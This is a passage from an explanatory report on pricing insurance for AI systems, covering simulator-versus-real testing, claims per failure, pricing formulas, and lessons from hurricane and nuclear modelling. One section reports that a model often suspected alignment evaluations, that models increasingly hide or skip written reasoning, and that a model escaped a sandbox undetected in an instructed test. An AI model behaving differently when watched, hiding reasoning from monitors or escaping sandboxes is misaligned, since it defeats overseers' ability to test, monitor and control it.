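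Now suppose that only three of the 11 simulated near-misses match a real one. The corrected rate is still 3.45%, but the typical error is at least 0.94 points, and the engineers would have got a better estimate by ignoring the simulator. So one simulator can be much more useful than another with the same failure rate if more of its failures match real ones.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tried this on a robot arm that picks up and places objects, using 60 paired trials and up to 700 additional simulated ones. Scores in the simulator and on the real robot had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The method made the confidence interval 14% narrower, saving over 25% of the real trials needed to reach the same width without a simulator. With a second control system and a correlation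 of 0.59, it saved over 20%. Adding more simulated trials soon stopped helping, as in the near-miss example.

Without the starting position that the second system found hardest, that system did well with most objects. The correlation then fell to about −0.05, and the simulator was no use. This is a bad sign for insurers, who mostly want to cover systems that rarely fail.

A related method, control variates, lets the tester decide how far to trust the simulator. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use this estimator, where F is the real measurement, G the simulated measurement of the same scenario and G′ the measurement in k additional simulated runs:

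estimate = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

With β = 1, this is the prediction-powered formula. With β = 0, the simulator drops out. The tester sets β from the correlation ρ between the paired measurements, and with the best choice the variance is:

variance = (1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

No number of simulated runs can reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate below 1 − ρ² times the variance from the real data alone, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. With a correlation of 0.7, simulation can at best cut the variance roughly in half, about as much as doubling the number of real tests would.

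Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested the method on a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.995. Using 138 paired scenes and 781 simulated ones reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, and matching this without the simulator would have taken 807 real scenes. Across two measurements and two types of road, reductions ranged from 69.5% to 82.9%. On a four-legged robot, where the correlation was only 0.07, the variance fell by 0.3%. The researchers then used 50 of the 200 pairs to train a small model that predicts the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62. The variance was then about 6% lower than with real tests alone.

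The large gains are for averages of quantities that every run produces, such as a distance. Luo and colleagues say their method doesn't address extreme outcomes and needs scenarios drawn fairly from real use, whereas companies often collect the interesting ones. Badithela and colleagues say control-variate intervals can be too narrow when there are few pairs, so a stated 90% interval may contain the truth less than 90% of the time.

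For rare failures, paired runs have the same limit as an ordinary test that finds no failures. If the retailer checks 1,000 real conversations, recreates each one in the simulator, and finds no failure in either set, the rectifier is zero and the corrected rate equals the simulator's rate. But up to 0.3% of real conversations could still contain a failure that the simulator misses. Paired runs seem more promising for common warning signs such as near-misses, if the insurer can find out how often those signs lead to a claim.

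### What a single failure does to confidence

A bare count of real-world failures may not be detailed enough to reveal a gap between the simulated and real failure rates. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when an assessor knows that a failure occurred but not its type. They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method then finds the most sceptical set of beliefs consistent with them.

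Their example is a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by staying silent when it should intervene. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor's total failure probability is below about one in nine billion per decision, and wants to reach 95% confidence in some upper limit. As long as no failures occur, the assessor needs to observe the same number of decisions whether or not they distinguish the two types of failure.

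The requirements differ once a failure occurs. If the first failure comes after roughly 900 billion clean decisions, an assessor who ignores the type of failure needs about ten billion more to return to 95%. One who takes the type into account needs about ten trillion, provided there is evidence that neither type can be rarer than some minimum. Without that evidence, no number of clean decisions is enough, because a sceptic could have believed that a good monitor never makes this particular mistake, in which case seeing it once would prove that the monitor isn't good.

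An insurer doesn't have to be this sceptical, and the infinite requirement is probably due more to worst-case reasoning than to monitors. Still, the comparison shows that a vague record can justify more confidence than a detailed record of the same events. However, if the retailer logs only "wrong answer about a refund", the insurer can't tell refunds promised in error, which cost money, from refunds wrongly refused, which may lead to a different kind of claim.

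Salako and Muhammad also relaxed the assumption that outcomes are independent. Clean decisions at first raised the conservative confidence, but eventually lowered it towards zero. A very long clean record can mean that the monitor is good, or that it has only run in easy conditions.

### How well researchers have measured the gap

Self-driving vehicles have the most developed simulators, so the evidence on the gap between simulation and reality should be best there. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed that evidence in October 2026, selecting 235 studies from 4,195 publications. In about three quarters of the selected studies, researchers tried to reduce the gap, and 94% of the studies report some form of measurement or validation.

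Most of these measurements, however, are only indirectly related to insurance claims. In 107 studies, researchers compared sensor data or what the software detected in it, for example whether it recognized as many pedestrians in simulated images as in real ones. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions or the time left before one, and 23 reported no metric at all. The survey concludes that this work doesn't establish which discrepancies change the result of a test. It is therefore unclear whether more realistic rain, for example, would make a simulator's crash rate more accurate.

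The survey also cites studies in which failures found in simulation only partly carried over to a physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Comparing simulators could give an insurer an inexpensive check. If one gives a failure rate of 1% and another gives 3%, at least one of them is off by at least one percentage point. Agreement between them wouldn't prove the rate is right, since both could have the same error.

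### Models that suspect a test

A language model can often pick up clues that a conversation is artificial, whereas a car's braking software cannot tell whether the road is real. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

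A model that suspects a test may not act on that suspicion, and a question about a late parcel probably arouses less suspicion than a scenario built to tempt a model into misbehaving. But if suspicion does change behavior, the simulated failure rate could be far too low. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and a tester runs 1,000 conversations without a failure. If the model was suspicious in 96% of them, only about 40 show how it behaves when it isn't. The upper bound on the failure probability in unsuspecting conversations is then about 7%, rather than the 0.3% the tester would get by counting all 1,000. A simulation could also overstate the failure rate, if a model takes less care because it thinks nothing is real.

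Testers can read a model's written reasoning and set aside the runs in which it mentions a test, but this remedy is becoming less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, conclude that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models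 do this in ordinary use, but a tester who finds no mention of a test can't be sure that the model didn't suspect one.

Another AISI experiment shows how far a test rate can be from one an insurer could use. Researchers told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in only about 16% of all runs. The tested version also had its safeguards switched off, so neither the 45% nor the 16% is the failure rate of the product that customers use. The test also didn't measure how often anyone would give the product such an instruction.

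The retailer can instead have people check a random sample of real conversations, where the agent has no test to recognize. But to show that the agent fails less than once in 500,000 conversations, the retailer would need to have 1.5 million checked without a failure being found, and the agent holds only a million a year.

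## How does a failure rate become an expected claim?

Most failures of the retailer's agent never lead to a claim, although the examples so far have treated every failure as one. For a claim to be paid, the failure has to cost someone money, that person has to notice and ask for compensation, the retailer has to be legally responsible, and the policy has to cover the loss. The share of failures that meet all these conditions matters as much to the price as the failure rate does, and testing the agent doesn't reveal it.

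### From failure to payment

A hypothetical travel agency's chatbot also holds one million conversations a year. Tests show that it gives a wrong answer in one conversation out of 2,000. One failure in 100 becomes a paid claim, and a paid claim costs $8,000 on average:

expected loss = 1,000,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/100 × $8,000 = $40,000

That is 500 failures and five claims a year. The expected loss is the same as the retailer's, although this chatbot fails 250 times as often. With the same test results, the expected loss would be $4,000 if only one failure in 1,000 led to a claim, and $200,000 if one in 20 did.

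The figure of one in 100 is the product of four shares. Of the 500 wrong answers, perhaps 200 cost the customer something. Twenty of those customers notice and demand compensation, the agency is liable to ten of them, and its policy covers five. If an underwriter's guess at each share is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of four. The retailer's premium allowed for an error of about a third.

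The shares also depend heavily on the type of loss. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund may never find out that the refusal was wrong. A firm whose coding agent deletes the firm's database notices at once and can claim without suing anyone first, so a much larger share of these failures should end in a payment.

Policy terms then determine how much the insurer pays. Say half of the agency's claims are for $2,000 and half for $14,000, which gives the average of $8,000. With a $5,000 deductible, the insurer pays nothing on the small claims and $9,000 on the large ones, or $4,500 on average. Subtracting the deductible from the average claim would give only $3,000.

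Policies typically also have aggregation clauses, which set out when several losses count as one. Suppose an error in the agency's data gives 25 customers the same wrong answer and each loses $8,000. With a $10,000 deductible per loss, the insurer pays nothing if these count as 25 separate losses, but $190,000 if they count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies state directly whether similar errors from one bad dataset are a single loss. Insurers fought over similar wording after the attacks on the Twin Towers, when billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks were one event or two.

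They also advise insurers to exclude losses that originate in the underlying AI model, since these could affect many customers at once. A claims adjuster would then have to work out whether the model or the agency's own setup caused a wrong answer, for instance by rerunning the prompts on the model alone. They concede this is often impossible without proper logs. A performance evaluation counts the wrong answer whatever its cause, so its failure rate can include many failures that the policy doesn't cover.

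### What medical malpractice shows

Researchers have measured how often negligent injuries lead to claims in medicine. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) estimated that negligence caused 27,179 injuries in one state's hospitals, compared with 3,570 malpractice claims. The number of claims was 13% of the number of negligent injuries, but this ratio overstates how often those injuries led to claims, because most of the claims they sampled concerned events that didn't meet their definition of a negligent injury. They also matched more than 30,000 patient records to claims, and *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, a US government summary of the study, reports that 1.53% of negligent injuries led to a claim.

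Applying 1.53% to the statewide total gives about 416 claims, or 12% of those filed. On these figures, halving the number of negligent injuries would have removed only about 6% of claims. Some of the other claims presumably failed, but defending against them still cost money. If AI claims are similar, an insurer could know a system's failure rate perfectly and still know little about most of the claims it will receive. Chat logs may make unfounded claims easier to reject than they are in medicine, but there isn't enough data yet to tell.

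An insurer could measure the ratio for AI systems by following known failures and counting how many become claims. At one claim per 100 failures, an estimate accurate to about 10% needs 100 claims, or about 10,000 failures. The travel agency would take 20 years to produce that many failures.

Simulations of insurance markets have to assume a figure for a similar step. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates how insurance affects firms' adoption of AI, fixes the rate at which losses on tasks become cash losses at 0.70, while varying several other settings. Fixing the rate makes simulated markets easier to compare, but it provides no evidence of the real rate.

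### A pricing formula for AI agents

Written out, the pricing formula that Trout and colleagues published in July 2026 is:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The last three factors adjust for system design, industry and shared failures. Exposure would be measured by actual AI use, such as the number of calls to a model, because revenue is a poor measure of how much a firm relies on AI. The formula is only schematic and has no term for the insurer's expenses.

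One proposal is to use performance evaluation scores as "quasi-actuarial data" until claims records mature, since the scores, like an actuarial table, show how often each type of failure occurs. Under this proposal, the scores have two advantages over a real table besides being available now. They are system-specific, which matters because two products built on the same model can fail at very different rates, which an industry average hides. They are also forward-looking, because they describe the current version of a system.

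Both advantages are real, but they apply to failures rather than claims. The formula has no separate term for claims per failure, so either the probability or the severity has to account for it. If the travel agency's underwriter takes the probability from tests (one in 2,000) and the severity from past claims ($8,000), the expected loss is $4 million, a hundred times too high. The formula gives the right answer if severity is $80, the average cost of all failures, including the 99 in 100 that cost the insurer nothing. But the recommended sources for typical severity, incident data and the cost of similar incidents without AI, mostly cover failures that somebody noticed and reported.

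An insurer that ranks customers by their systems' failure rates can also get the order wrong. Another agency's chatbot fails only once in 4,000 conversations, but it advises on visas, where a mistake can ruin a trip. One in 20 of its failures leads to a claim. Over a million conversations a year, it produces an expected 12.5 claims, compared with five for the chatbot that fails twice as often. A sector factor could correct for this, but the insurer would need claims data, or at least a good guess, to set it.

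Tests of an AI system also can't predict how readily people will sue. Trout and colleagues cite a count of about 800 AI-related lawsuits by American consumers in 2025, up 140% in a year. Their index of AI use grew even faster, so the increase doesn't show that people have become more litigious. Still, a court ruling or a well-publicized settlement could double the number of claims per failure without changing any test score.

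The system factor can cause double counting. The proposal includes discounts for good safeguards and notes that cyber insurers give up to 25%. But a performance evaluation of the whole system already reflects its safeguards. If a filter halves the number of wrong answers, the evaluation has already halved the price. An insurer that then takes off another 25% undercharges by a quarter, unless the filter also prevents losses that the tests missed.

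Fortune (2025) reported that Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* mentions policies covering up to $50 million in losses. The company's certification standard requires performance evaluations every quarter, so the company would benefit if insurers based their prices on them. The report has more than 30 other authors, including people at insurers, universities and AI developers, though it states that they don't necessarily endorse every claim. The report predicts that insurers will learn from early audits which evaluation methods best predict losses, which implies that nobody knows yet.

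### How a decision threshold changes liability

Two types of failure can lead to very different claims, and changing a single setting can make one rarer and the other more common. In *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021, since revised), Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki study classifiers that sort cases into two groups. A mammography classifier, for example, scores each examination and flags those above a threshold for follow-up. Lowering the threshold means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. A developer who picks the threshold with the highest accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, although a missed cancer can lead to a far larger claim.

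Their cost for each error includes the chance that it leads to a paid claim:

cost of a false alarm = follow-up care + 0.1% × size of a false-alarm claim

cost of a missed cancer = 2% × size of a missed-cancer claim

Follow-up care costs $1,191 in their screening example. Claim sizes vary across 1,000 scenarios, from ordinary years to waves of litigation, and a missed-cancer claim averages about $608,000. They look for the threshold with the lowest conditional value-at-risk, which here is the average annual loss in the worst 5% of scenarios. The solution is to flag a woman if her chance of having cancer is above:

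cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed cancer)

with both costs taken from those worst scenarios. On average, a missed cancer costs ten times as much as a false alarm, which would put the cutoff at about 9%. In the worst scenarios it costs 82 times as much, and the cutoff falls to 1.2%. For a network that screens 50,000 women a year, 0.8% of whom have cancer, the three choices compare like this:

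| Threshold chosen for | Flags a woman if her chance of cancer is above | Women flagged | Cancers found | Average loss in the worst 5% of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 50% | 0.01% | 1% | $39 million |
| Lowest expected loss | about 9% | 0.8% | 16% | $33 million |
| Lowest tail loss | 1.2% | 15.9% | 67% | $22 million |

The accuracy-based threshold raises the tail loss by 77%. In a second example, with women who already have symptoms or abnormal results, it raises the loss by 297%, to almost four times the minimum.

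Accuracy is too easy a measure to beat, at least for screening. When 0.8% of women have cancer, a classifier that flags nobody is 99.2% accurate, but no hospital would use it. American screening programs recall 11.6% of women and find 87% of cancers. Follow-up care also makes up 84% of the expected loss in the screening example, and the proposed insurance wouldn't cover it.

The results depend strongly on the 2% chance that a missed cancer becomes a paid claim. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki base this figure partly on studies in which 1.5% to 3% of negligent injuries led to a claim and 38% to 73% of claims were paid. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.6% to 2.2%, so 2% is near the top of the range. The threshold with the lowest tail loss flags only 2.7% of women and finds 31% of cancers when they lower the chance to 0.5%, and flags 71% of women when they raise it to 20% as a stress test.

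Claims per failure can therefore change which version of a system looks safest to an insurer, as well as how much cover costs. A threshold set purely to limit financial losses would miss more cancers if patients sued less. Doctors value finding cancer for its own sake, so that aim can conflict with limiting losses.

### Pricing an agent's actions

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, include more of the chain in their loss formula. Their method, trace-economic underwriting, is for AI agents that act through software tools. An agent's trace is the log of its actions. The unit of risk is one episode, meaning one customer, one task and one trace, since the same command can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a bank's live database. They limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because an insurer can't compare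 episodes if the agent might do anything. For each episode:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the probability of a claim, v is a score for how clearly the log shows that the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer bears. The last factor is the average payment on a loss of size S, after a deductible D and up to a limit C.

To estimate p, the method scores each action on how hard it is to reverse, then weights that score by how much the action affects, how uncertain the agent is, when the action happens and how easily an investigator could attribute the damage. In one worked example, an agent repairs some code and then runs a migration on a company's live database without a trial run. The estimated failure probability rises from 5.9% to 22.6% at the migration and ends at 22.1%. Multiplying that final probability by the $29,200 at stake gives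 an expected loss of $6,453, and a loading for very bad outcomes brings the premium to $12,324. The calculation makes no reduction for failures that nobody notices or for a deductible.

In a synthetic portfolio of 25,000 episodes, charging every customer the same price gave an average error of $17,700 per episode, and trace-based pricing cut this to $569. The flat price was bound to do badly, because the simulated customers' average assets at risk ranged from $2,000 to $250,000.

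The simulation gives the pricing method risk features that closely track the failure probability it has to estimate. For each episode, the simulation draws a hidden failure probability and adds a little random noise to produce the risk features of the agent's actions. It defines the correct loss as the hidden probability times the average severity for that kind of task. The underwriter estimates this loss from the risk features. The estimated and hidden probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 means they rank the episodes identically.

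The score was much weaker on 5,000 real traces from coding agents. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, was 0.637, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A neural network trained on the raw sequence of actions reached only 0.676, so the traces may not contain much more information about failure. Xu and colleagues prefer their simpler score because a customer or claims adjuster can check it. They also warn that the pattern can reverse in customer service, where an agent may fail by doing too little. Even a score with a perfect AUC would only separate failed tasks from successful ones, and an agent that fails to fix a bug often causes no financial loss.

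Xu and colleagues also had experts review the labels that their rules gave to 300 real traces. A second expert accepted 295 of them unchanged, but saw labels that were already filled in, which makes agreement more likely than if both had worked independently. The reviewers fully accepted the reasoning behind the loss in 53.7% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. The dollar amounts come from scenarios based on public incidents because no closed insurance claims were available. Xu and colleagues say that the review supports the labels but not the size of the losses, and that their results are not final insurance rates.

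### Accuracy against simulated losses

The $569 is the average gap between an estimated loss and a simulated expected loss. An underwriter's estimates can closely match the simulation and still be far from real claims. Suppose the simulation assumes five times as many claims per failure as actually occur. An episode with a simulated expected loss of $5,000 then has a real expected loss of $1,000, and an estimate of $5,100 is $100 too high in the simulation but $4,100 too high in reality.

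Premiums can also fall short of claims even when estimates of expected loss are accurate. Xu and colleagues tested this by drawing random losses in the same kind of simulation. With the tail loading from the database example, premiums covered one period's claims and administration only 23.8% of the time. A loading more than three times as large raised this to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

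Once real claims arrive, an insurer will need a different measure of accuracy. If one episode in 100 leads to a $50,000 claim, the correct expected loss is $500 per episode. That estimate differs from the actual loss in each episode by $990 on average. An estimate of zero differs by only $500 on average, because it is exactly right 99 times out of 100. The insurer has to compare total claims with total expected losses over large groups of episodes, which requires the claims records that testing was supposed to replace.

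## How did catastrophe models gain acceptance where claims were too few?

Hurricane insurers also have too few claims records to set prices from. A coastal insurer may collect premiums for decades before a major storm, so its own claims are a poor guide to what storms cost in an average year. Property insurers now usually price hurricane coverage with a catastrophe model, which simulates many possible disasters to estimate losses to a set of insured properties or firms. Such models had existed for five years before most of the industry adopted them in response to a single storm.

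### Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on August 24, 1992. No major hurricane had made landfall in the state for 17 years, according to AIR Worldwide's *25 Years Later*. Many insurers relied on past claims, projections from those claims, and underwriters' judgment, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). Karen Clark had founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987 to offer simulations instead. AIR had about 30 clients when the storm hit, Clark says in Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017).

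Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, AIR warned its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. The industry's early projections were around $5 billion. In *If Hurricane Andrew II hit Miami today*, Clark admits to not fully believing AIR's number either, and recalls a Lloyd's underwriter who dismissed the damage as "a few mobile homes and an Air Force base". About three weeks after landfall, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hurricane Iniki Adds to Burden Of US Insurers* (1992) still put Andrew's insured losses at $7.8 billion. The trade magazine Insurance & Technology reports that insurers had come to regard $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost them, and that they took about nine months to accept the higher estimate.

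Hurricane Andrew's final insured loss was about $15.5 billion. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), eleven insurers became insolvent, leaving nearly 25,000 claims worth $500 million unpaid. In November 1992, Clark argued in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that the storm was far from the worst the industry should expect.

AIR's estimate of the loss from Hurricane Andrew was 16% too low, while the industry's estimates were too low by half or more. But AIR already knew where the storm had landed and how strong it was, so this comparison tested how well the model estimated damage from a given storm. It couldn't test the model's estimate of how often such storms occur, which matters just as much to a price. Many accounts of this episode come from people who sell models, including Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for AIR, but nobody disputes the size of the loss.

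New reinsurers in Bermuda soon built their business on catastrophe models, risking their own capital on them. Fortune's *A new way to bet on disasters* (1997) reported that reinsurers worldwide collected some $6 billion a year for covering about $50 billion of natural-disaster risk.

### From a simulated storm to an insurer's loss

A hurricane model starts with a catalog of simulated storms. Each has a track, a strength and an annual rate, which is the average number of times it should occur each year. Modelers fit these rates to weather records, which contain many more storms than an insurer's claims files. For each storm, the model calculates the windspeed at every insured address, converts it into damage for the type of building there, and applies the deductible and limit of each policy. According to Clark, this structure has hardly changed since the first models.

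Suppose a simulated storm brings winds of 120 miles an hour to a house worth $400,000, and houses of that type lose an average of 10% of their value at that speed. The damage is $40,000, so after an $8,000 deductible the insurer pays $32,000. Real models apply the deductible to a range of possible damage, because applying it to the average understates the payment, as it did with the travel agency's claims. Adding up the payments for all insured houses gives the insurer's loss from that storm.

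Modelers can also simulate a past storm hitting today's buildings. Jayanta Guin of AIR later told Insurance & Technology that a repeat of Andrew would cost insurers $57 billion, given how much people had built there since 1992. An insurer that used only its old claims would have missed most of that increase.

### A three-event example

A real catalog has thousands of storms, but three made-up ones are enough to show how insurers use it. One storm has an annual rate of 0.10 and costs the insurer $10 million, another has a rate of 0.02 and costs $100 million, and the largest has a rate of 0.004 and costs $500 million. The average annual loss is the sum of each rate times its loss:

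0.10 × $10m + 0.02 × $100m + 0.004 × $500m = $1m + $2m + $2m = $5m

This is the expected loss. For its capital, the insurer also needs exceedance probabilities, the chances that a year brings a loss of at least a given size. If storms arrive at random with a combined rate of λ per year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ). The two storms that cost $100 million or more have a combined rate of 0.024, so:

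chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−0.024) = 2.37%, or about 1 in 42

The same calculation works for the other loss sizes:

| Loss from a single storm | Combined annual rate | Chance in any year |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million or more | 0.124 | about 1 in 9 |
| $100 million or more | 0.024 | about 1 in 42 |
| $500 million | 0.004 | about 1 in 250 |

An insurer that priced from its own claims could easily miss the larger storms. The chance that 17 years pass without a loss of $100 million or more is e^(−0.024 × 17), or about two in three. In that case, the insurer would see only $10 million storms and estimate the average annual loss at around $1 million, a fifth of the true figure.

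Pooling more houses on the same coast doesn't make annual losses more predictable, because one storm hits them all. The annual loss in the example has a standard deviation of about $35 million, or seven times the average, compared with 2% of the average for the thousand independent retailers.

The results also depend heavily on rates that nobody can measure well. Suppose the largest storm's annual rate is really 0.006 instead of 0.004. The average annual loss rises from $5 million to $6 million. But the storm's annual chance now exceeds 1 in 200, so an insurer that has to survive a 1-in-200 loss needs about $500 million instead of about $100 million. (With thousands of storms in the catalog, the change would be smoother.) A century of perfect weather records could hardly show which rate is right, because it would contain no such storm 67% of the time at the lower rate and 55% of the time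 at the higher one.

Simulating more years from the same catalog wouldn't settle the question either, just as more runs couldn't correct the simulated car's near-miss rate.

### Florida's review of hurricane models

Florida created a commission to review catastrophe models in 1995. The Florida Legislature's *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* states that one aim was to resolve conflicts among actuaries. Insurers can use a model the commission has accepted to justify their rates to the state's insurance regulator, but they may not adjust it. This stops them from altering a model until it gives the price they want, although they can still choose among several accepted models.

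The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out six groups of standards, covering modelers' qualifications, meteorology, statistics, damage to buildings, insurance calculations and software. Modelers have to compare their results with known hurricane losses, including claims data from Citizens, Florida's state-backed insurer. Because companies don't want competitors to see how their models work, a team of experts inspects each model at the company's site, and the commission can discuss trade secrets in closed meetings. It then votes on the standards in public.

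The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, and says accuracy can't mean matching known facts exactly. It defines a reliable model as one that gives statistically similar results each time, without known bias. So acceptance means that experts have examined a model and found its methods sound, but doesn't establish that the model's average annual loss is close to the true one. The review also depends on having enough experts. In November 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for meteorology, statistics and computing, although its visiting team had 11 members.

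The Actuarial Standards Board's standard on catastrophe modeling allows American actuaries to rely on a model that other specialists built if the actuaries understand its basic workings and judge it suitable for the task. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) follows the board's standards and warns that its results may not be appropriate for other uses. An actuary pricing AI cover would similarly have to judge whether a test designed to help a developer decide when to release a model is suitable for setting premiums.

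### When accepted models disagree

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) insures about 293,000 buildings against wind and hail. TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) gives results for this one portfolio from four leading models, which simulate hurricanes and severe thunderstorms at their long-term average rates:

| Model | Average annual loss | Change from the year before | 1-in-100 annual loss |
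|---|---|---|---|
| Cotality | $296 million | +0.4% | $5.4 billion |
| Impact Forecasting | $323 million | +9.4% | $5.4 billion |
| RMS | $374 million | +3.7% | $6.3 billion |
| Verisk | $465 million | +20.2% | $7.7 billion |

The highest average is 57% above the lowest, and the highest 1-in-100 loss is 44% above the lowest. These differences can't come from the buildings, which are the same in every row.

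Updating a model can also change its estimate. Impact Forecasting used the same version in both years, so its 9.4% increase came from growth and other changes in what TWIA insured. If those changes affected every model about equally, Verisk's new version raised its estimate by roughly another 10%, while Cotality's new version lowered its estimate by about 8%. The risk to a given house on the Texas coast can't have both risen and fallen. The report warns that modelers have only "very sparse data" on actual losses for calibrating their models, and that material inaccuracies are possible.

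Users deal with the disagreement by blending the results. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reinsures the state's home insurers, used six accepted models for its 2026 rates. It ranked them by expected loss and weighted them 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, so an extreme model has little influence on the price. A committee at TWIA also recommended weights that depend on which models give the highest and lowest figures. However, blending doesn't correct an error that all the models share, and their estimates of how often major storms occur are all based on much the same history.

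Insurers have done worst with risks they did not model at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews several such cases. Trout is also the lead author of the AI pricing formula in the previous section. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, standard commercial policies in the United States typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers, who explicitly model pandemics, coped fairly well, while property insurers lost heavily on business interruption cover.

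Trout concludes that insurers price risks competently when they recognize them, even if the probabilities are uncertain, and fail badly with risks they haven't considered. But it's easier to tell these two kinds of risk apart in hindsight. Trout notes in the same article that earlier terrorist attacks had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Insurers in 2001 therefore knew about terrorism and still charged nothing for it.

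### Wildfire models in California

Wildfire models had existed for more than 20 years before California let insurers use them to set rates. The California Department of Insurance's *Department of Insurance expanding coverage for Californians who need it most* (2025) says that every other state already allowed this. In August 2025, the department completed a six-month public review of models from Verisk, Karen Clark and Company, and Moody's. The department argued that rates based on models could include credit for homeowners who make their homes safer, unlike rates based on past losses.

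In return, insurers that use the models have to commit to selling cover in areas with high wildfire risk. The early results are disputed. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, reports a count by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, which found that ten insurers had requested or secured $571 million in rate increases under the new rules and promised about 12,189 new policies. Only five of the ten had committed to sell more. The department called these figures "incomplete and premature" but hadn't published its own count. The figures concern how many policies insurers sell, so they don't show whether the models estimate fire losses correctly.

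Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) says that two of the January 2025 Los Angeles fires fell within its modeled range. This is weak evidence, because a wide enough range contains almost any loss. In the three-event example, a $500 million storm falls within the modeled range whether its rate is 1 in 250 years or 1 in 25, but the two rates lead to very different premiums. To check a rate, modelers have to compare how often large losses occur with how often the model predicts them, over many years or regions.

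Technical review also doesn't guarantee lasting acceptance. Ding (2026) reports in *New California Insurance Commissioner's Bold Plan For State-Run Wildfire Insurance* that the incoming commissioner, Jane Kim, could transform the market by having the state insure wildfire risk.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear reactors are a closer parallel to AI systems than storms are, because engineers build them and calculate how often they are likely to fail. The calculation starts with an event such as a broken pipe and multiplies its rate by the chance that each safety system then fails. In a made-up example, a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, a break that neither pump can handle occurs once in 10 million reactor-years. But if a shared power fault also disables both pumps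 one time in 1,000, the rate is 11 times higher, so an estimate that leaves out the fault would be far too low even if the data on each pump were accurate.

The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study estimated that serious core damage would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout cites a 1981 analysis of insurance premiums, which found that insurers were charging as if the rate were about once in 400, or 50 times higher. According to Trout, a later study of actual events showed that the insurers' rate was more accurate.

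Which estimate better fits the accident record depends on the period. By a rough count, American power reactors ran for about 400 reactor-years from 1976 to 1981 and had one core melt, at Three Mile Island in 1979. This matches the insurers' figure of 1 in 400 almost exactly, though one accident is too few to estimate a rate reliably. By the end of 2025, the total was nearly 5,000 reactor-years, still with only one melt. A rate of 1 in 400 would have produced about 12 melts. A rate of 1 in 20,000 would have produced about 0.25 on average, with more than a one-in-five chance of at least one.

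The American record since 1975 is therefore compatible with the calculated rate but not with the insurers' rate, unless reactors became much safer after 1979, which is plausible. The worldwide record fits the calculated rate less well. Counting Chernobyl and the three reactors that melted at Fukushima, there has been roughly one melt per 4,000 reactor-years since 1975, although the American study didn't cover Chernobyl's design. At Fukushima, a single tsunami knocked out backup power at several reactors, like the shared fault in the pump example.

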